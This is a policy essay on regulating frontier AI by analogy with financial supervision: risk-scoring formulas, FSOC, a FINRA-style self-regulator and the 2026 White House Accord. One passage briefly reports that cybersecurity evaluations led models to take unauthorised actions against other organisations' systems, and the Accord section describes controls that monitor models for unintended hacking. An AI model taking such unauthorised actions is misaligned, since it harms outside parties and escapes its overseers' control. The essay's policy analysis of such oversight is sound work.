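| | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | None given | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | It has many tools and a lasting memory, but can't release code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Only about 400 researchers use it, but its code feeds into other systems |

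Multiplying the best estimates gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, but regulators would use the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the strictest class, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The ranges are wide partly because the developer did not fully disclose which tools the model could use, so withholding information can lead to a stricter classification.

Two other measures determine what the developer must do. The first is hours of safety testing, with less weight given to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model. Model X's 1,680 hours come to 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. The second is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would therefore have to isolate the model further, stop it from writing code for other systems, keep its user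 base and tools unchanged, and let independent evaluators test it. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are only illustrations.

### Can anyone measure the inputs?

Compute is the easiest input to check, because it leaves records of chips and electricity. The other two depend heavily on judgement. Using the bottom of each range, Model X would score 1.65 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of its score using the top. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables so that different assessors reach the same answer, but no one has written them.

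Because models are scored against the industry's leaders, Model X's autonomy score would halve if a rival released a system twice as autonomous as today's leader. Its blast radius would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ even at the top of the range, and Model X would leave the strictest class without having become any safer. Mehta would tighten the rules for the whole industry when the combined score rises quickly, but if every model became twice as autonomous at once, none of the scores would change. The plan partly allows for this by also tracking dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks of autonomous work.

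Reach can also change without anyone deciding to extend it. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute led to models taking unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. A model that its developer believed was isolated would have had a reach score near zero. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but this helps only if the minimum is high enough.

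If regulators later extended the formula to products on sale, it would miss a modest model that everyone used, as would the EU AI Act's computing threshold. A model with 10²⁵ operations, an autonomy score of 0.2 and the maximum reach would score 2 × 10²⁴, which is 4% of the threshold for the strictest class.

Developers could try to manipulate the scores, as banks did with their own estimates of risk. Bank regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement. Mehta would similarly publish a standard score next to the developer's own and allow outside audits. Mehta concedes that the measures could give false assurance because they resemble bank regulation but lack the conditions that make it work. He proposes testing them in a voluntary pilot before anyone relies on them, which seems right.

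### Who could compel a developer?

Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control office receive the reports and that CAISI, the department's model-testing centre, assess them. Neither body can require developers to report incidents or punish them for not reporting. The power used against Anthropic in June 2026 covers only who may receive a technology, so Congress would have to pass a law before the clearinghouse could require reports.

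FSOC could not fill the gap by designating a developer, because the law lets it designate only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets related to financial activities. It can study and warn about a risk from an AI company, but the company can ignore the warning.

A developer designated as systemically important would probably challenge the designation in court, as MetLife did. It could argue that the agency had not shown how likely the developer was to fail, how exactly the harm would spread, or whether the benefits of designation justified the cost. The blast-radius measure estimates only how much damage a model could do, so it would not answer these objections. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by writing the criteria into law, for example by covering every developer above a certain size, instead of leaving an agency to prove the danger case by case.

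### What FSOC has done about AI

FSOC first named AI as a risk in its December 2023 annual report (Insurance Journal, 2023). At a meeting in December 2025, it announced a working group on AI with three aims: to help financial regulators use AI, to find rules that discourage responsible use of AI by financial firms, and to assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the meeting that "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could hold the industry back.

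FSOC and the Treasury then held four roundtables with financial firms, technology companies and regulators, ending on 19 May 2026. At one in April, participants discussed how to certify and check AI systems that pass through several suppliers, and some wanted industries to pool data on AI-related cyber risks (FSOC, 2026). At the last one, participants asked regulators to help settle who is liable when AI agents buy and sell on a customer's behalf (FSOC, 2026). The stated purpose of the recommendations that will follow is to remove barriers to innovation.

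The Council has also looked at the AI investment boom. In March 2026 its staff reported that the large cloud companies might be starting to borrow more to build data centres. Its committee on systemic risk advised watching for obligations that may not show up fully on those companies' balance sheets. This is a sensible use of a council, since banks, insurers and funds have different regulators but can all lend to the same projects. Staff also warned that AI would make fraud easier to commit on a large scale.

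FSOC does not appear to have published a list of which financial firms depend on which AI models. Such a list would show where firms rely on the same models, and FSOC is well placed to make one because its members supervise most of these firms. State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal agencies have. In September they warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026).

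### An international board for AI

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "geotechnology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Mehta prefers to copy the Basel Committee, which agrees common standards for banks that each country applies through its own supervisor. Under this approach, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office would run their own clearinghouses, use the same reporting form and recognise each other's work. Mehta thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to discourage developers from moving to avoid the rules.

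The FSB cannot give orders either. It works because its members include authorities that can give orders to banks in their own countries, and because members review each other's progress. An AI board made up of the bodies Mehta names would have less enforcement power among its members, because only the AI Office can order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. The board could still be useful if it gave the AI Office the British and American testers' findings.

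## Self-regulation under government supervision: proposals for a FINRA for AI

Besides the public supervisors discussed so far, American finance relies on self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their own industry under a government agency's supervision. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. During 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, the Treasury Secretary and several others took up the idea of a FINRA for AI. Congress has not created one, and at the end of the year the United States has a voluntary agreement that lacks most of FINRA's powers.

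### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms and their individual brokers have to join FINRA before they can trade securities. Mark Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the SEC, the securities regulator that supervises FINRA.

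Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep records of the investment advice their chatbots give. Its staff draft a rule and its board votes on it. According to a second article by Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who can't have significant business ties to a member firm. The public can comment, and the rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it, often within a few months. A minor change can take effect at once, but the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

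If a broker ignores the rule, FINRA can fine the broker, order the broker to repay customers, or suspend or bar the broker from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the power grid and horse racing.

### FINRA's record

In 1994 researchers showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never used odd-numbered eighths of a dollar when quoting prices for many popular shares. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran Nasdaq and was supposed to police the dealers, who had a large say in running the association. The SEC later required more diverse boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

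Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in December 2008, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor and owned a brokerage that was a FINRA member. But he ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine. The SEC had that authority but did not use it, despite receiving detailed warnings for years. FINRA later set up a whistleblower office, which may bring in more tips but does not extend its authority to investment advisers.

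The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more ordinary wrongdoing in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They found that about 7% of advisers had a history of misconduct, and that past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so these figures suggest that it was too forgiving. The study does not show that a government agency would have been stricter, however. The researchers could also count repeat offenders only because FINRA publishes records on individual advisers.

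The SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives several times and, Thomas writes, has always concluded that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA did not exist. At a House hearing in March 2026, witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but come under closer SEC oversight. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported the criticism that FINRA's programme to modernise its rules was a "path towards securities industry appeasement".

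None of this record concerns systemic risk. The brokerage arms of Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were FINRA members in 2008, but their parent companies were not.

### The proposals of April to August 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made his first proposal in April. He argued that competition was pushing AI developers to cut back on safety. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. A developer that tests longer releases its models later and loses customers, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a minimum standard. A body that all developers had to join, with an exemption from antitrust law, could hold them to the same standard.

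His plan was for Congress to give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI had joined. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological danger, its developer would have to complete more tests before release. If the developer released it without completing them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. A new government agency would have the final say.

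Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for federal oversight in June, the month of the export controls on Fable 5. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI wanted to build on the expertise of CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. Anthropic proposed using a combination of financial measures to decide which developers the rules should cover.

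In a personal essay published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan, as did Elon Musk.

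Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers annoyed by the government's improvised restrictions. Both industries would help set the standards. It was still unclear how the government would fund the regulator, what the regulator would test, or what the SEC would do, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story.

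The SEC is a surprising choice, since it has no experience testing models for cyber or biological threats. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the power grid's equivalent of FINRA, so Fortune (2026) seems to be wrong in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee such bodies. The SEC's existing authority covers securities, so Congress would probably have to extend it before the SEC could oversee AI safety.

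Thomas's second article, on 30 July, filled in many of the missing details and revised the first. The supervisor would be built around CAISI's testers and sit in the Commerce Department instead of in a new agency. Developers would elect the industry's governors, whereas the April proposal gave each company its own seat.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the companies with the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled by August. An executive order could have started such a body, but only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law, and could buy AI only from companies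 that followed the agreed standards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

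- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

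A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

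Large financial firms organise their own risk controls in similar layers. AIG and Lehman Brothers had risk managers, outside auditors and independent directors, so few people in finance regard these layers as a substitute for a supervisor. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how much oversight they get. Each company chooses its own auditor and can leave the Accord without penalty.

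The Accord most resembles the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks, which the SEC's chairman judged a failure in 2008. The banks needed that programme for their European business. AI companies have less to lose by leaving the Accord, although leaving soon after a run of security incidents would look bad. If the auditors' reports reached the government, officials could later use what they learned from them to write a law.

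### How the designs compare

| | Thomas, July | Hassabis | Bessent plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations or more | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Not public | Six companies that signed |
| Supervisor | New regulator in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | The federal government | The SEC | None; a task force meets the companies |
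| Board | Independent majority of two or three | Independent technical experts | Not public | A committee of each company's own board |
| Enforcement | The SRO examines and imposes lighter penalties; the supervisor handles long suspensions and large fines | Eventually, no US release without review | Not public | None |
| Foreign models | Must meet the same rules | Must meet the same rules | Not public | Not covered unless the developer signs |

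Most of the enforcement details are Thomas's own. Examiners would audit how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A developer that didn't settle could appeal in stages up to a federal court, much as a broker can.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or examine a model like Mythos, and foreign staff couldn't get security clearances for the most sensitive tests. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified it.

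Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to control because their developers may have no business in the United States and no reason to cooperate. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would test such models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas accepts that this would not stop a determined individual, arguing that businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

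### Would the largest companies control it?

The Nasdaq scandal shows that members can make a self-regulatory body serve their own interests, and the danger may be greater in AI. Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. But he argues that the public and the supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. He also expects rivals to want one another examined, because each rule burdens some of them more than others.

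Rivalry should help when a rule divides the companies, but it won't help with a rule they all dislike, such as a long delay before they can use a new model internally. Some rivals also have a stake in each other's success. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic.

A public majority on the board only partly protects against industry influence. On a board with 12 public and 10 industry governors, the industry side needs just two public governors to win a vote. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This would keep out candidates the industry considers ignorant or hostile, but it would also let the industry veto the people meant to restrain it.

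Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. They compare a body funded by AI developers to the credit-rating agencies, which before 2008 took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated.

Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million, or roughly $17 million for each of a dozen members. The members could easily afford this, but the body would lose a twelfth of its income if one of them stopped paying. He would therefore charge companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. That spreads the burden, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves, would be major payers.

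A related fear is that large developers would write rules that are expensive to follow, to keep out new competitors. This seems less serious, because anyone training a frontier model already has to spend billions on computing. Members would still gain from moving the membership threshold in their favour, so Thomas has the supervisor set it.

### Would the government take it over?

The opposite worry is that self-regulation turns into ordinary regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) bases this objection on FINRA's history. A 1934 law gave the stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions. Each new layer of approval protects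 members from unfair treatment but reduces the speed that was one of the main reasons for having a self-regulator.

This history is accurate, but it doesn't count against supervision, because Congress stepped in when the private bodies had not done well enough alone. Even under supervision, FINRA can change a minor rule in a day and a major one in months. Thomas would limit the supervisor to editing rules on listed subjects and require it to give reasons. The supervisor could write a rule itself if the SRO missed a deadline for producing one.

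The Cato Institute would prefer several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already understands the risk the body tests for. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise a body that tests for hacking, and the health department might supervise one that tests for biological dangers. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Any decision to block a model or punish a company would either be made by an agency or be reviewed by one before it took effect.

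This would make good use of existing expertise, but it would also divide the information again. If the body for hacking found a way around a model's safeguards that also unlocked instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the biological testers would need to know that day. The Cato plan relies on CAISI to keep the agencies up to date, so CAISI would need a duty to pass on findings about particular models as well as general advances. Developers might also try to get their models classified under the most lenient body, as the plan acknowledges.

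### Would it replace public oversight?

Graham Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, published by the same institute, objects that the companies warning about AI are also asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to have a part in decisions.

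Thomas's design largely meets Steele's objection on paper. The supervisor would approve every rule and could punish developers directly or sanction the SRO for neglecting its work. But the Madoff case shows that formal powers are not enough. A government agency that routinely leaves daily supervision to a private body may lose the staff and the habit of doing it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the supervisor to examine a few developers itself each year.

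The objection has more force against the Accord. Politicians can point to the new auditors as evidence that they have dealt with the problem, which may make the three bills for a federal AI regulator harder to pass. But if an auditor found something alarming and its client ignored it, that would be a powerful argument for a law.

Even a well-supervised SRO would leave out some public concerns. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that people would trust a body that measured only the dangers companies and security agencies care about and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Other agencies could deal with those issues, but the public might not be satisfied with that arrangement.

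### The constitutional limit

American courts use the private nondelegation doctrine to limit how much government power Congress can give a private organisation. A private body can help to regulate if public officials keep the final say. An SRO for AI would need extensive government supervision to pass this test, because blocking one model could cost a company billions of dollars.

Self-regulators can face legal challenges when the government has too little control over them. When FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track process, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the lawsuit that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the case. The horse-racing authority has faced similar lawsuits. In 2022, another appeals court ruled that the government had too little control over the authority's rules, and Congress quickly gave the Federal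 Trade Commission power to change them.

Thomas tries to stay within the limit by requiring government approval of every rule and allowing appeals to the supervisor. His plan for the board is riskier. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so Thomas relies on the private board to protect AI oversight from politics, and only the board could remove its members. But the more independent of elected officials the board is, the easier it is to argue that private people are exercising public power without accountability.

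This would matter most for suspensions. If the SRO found that a model could help someone attack the power grid, waiting months for the supervisor's review would be dangerous, but the developer could cite the Alpine decision to challenge an immediate suspension. Thomas leaves the serious suspensions to the supervisor, which is legally safer but works only if its officials can decide within hours. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for such reviews, and setting rules in advance on whether a developer may keep a model running during an appeal.

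### Every developer, but not every user

Hardly anyone in the United States has authority over AI developers, which is a larger problem than the one in Premise 3, the division of oversight by sector. A self-regulatory organization with legal powers would fix much of this. Its examiners would have access to every leading company, including its unreleased models. If the same trick defeated three developers' safeguards, the examiners could discover it and warn the other developers. A bank or health regulator can't do this through the firms it supervises.

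The SRO would know much less about who depends on each model. Thomas limits its remit to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. A flaw that led a model to give slightly wrong advice to ten thousand clinics might fall outside that remit. The 10²⁶ threshold would also exclude any model below it, even one that many sectors relied on.

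None of the plans would make hospitals or banks report which closed models (those available only through the developer or a cloud company) they use. Thomas would, however, have companies declare that they had not tampered with the open-weight models they use. His supervisor could therefore end up with a list of the businesses that use a free Chinese model, but not of those that use Claude or ChatGPT.

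Extending the list to closed models would not be difficult, since developers and cloud companies know their business customers. Sector regulators would then have to say what each customer uses the model for, because an examiner who finds a flaw needs to know whether a hospital is using the model to write newsletters or to calculate drug doses.
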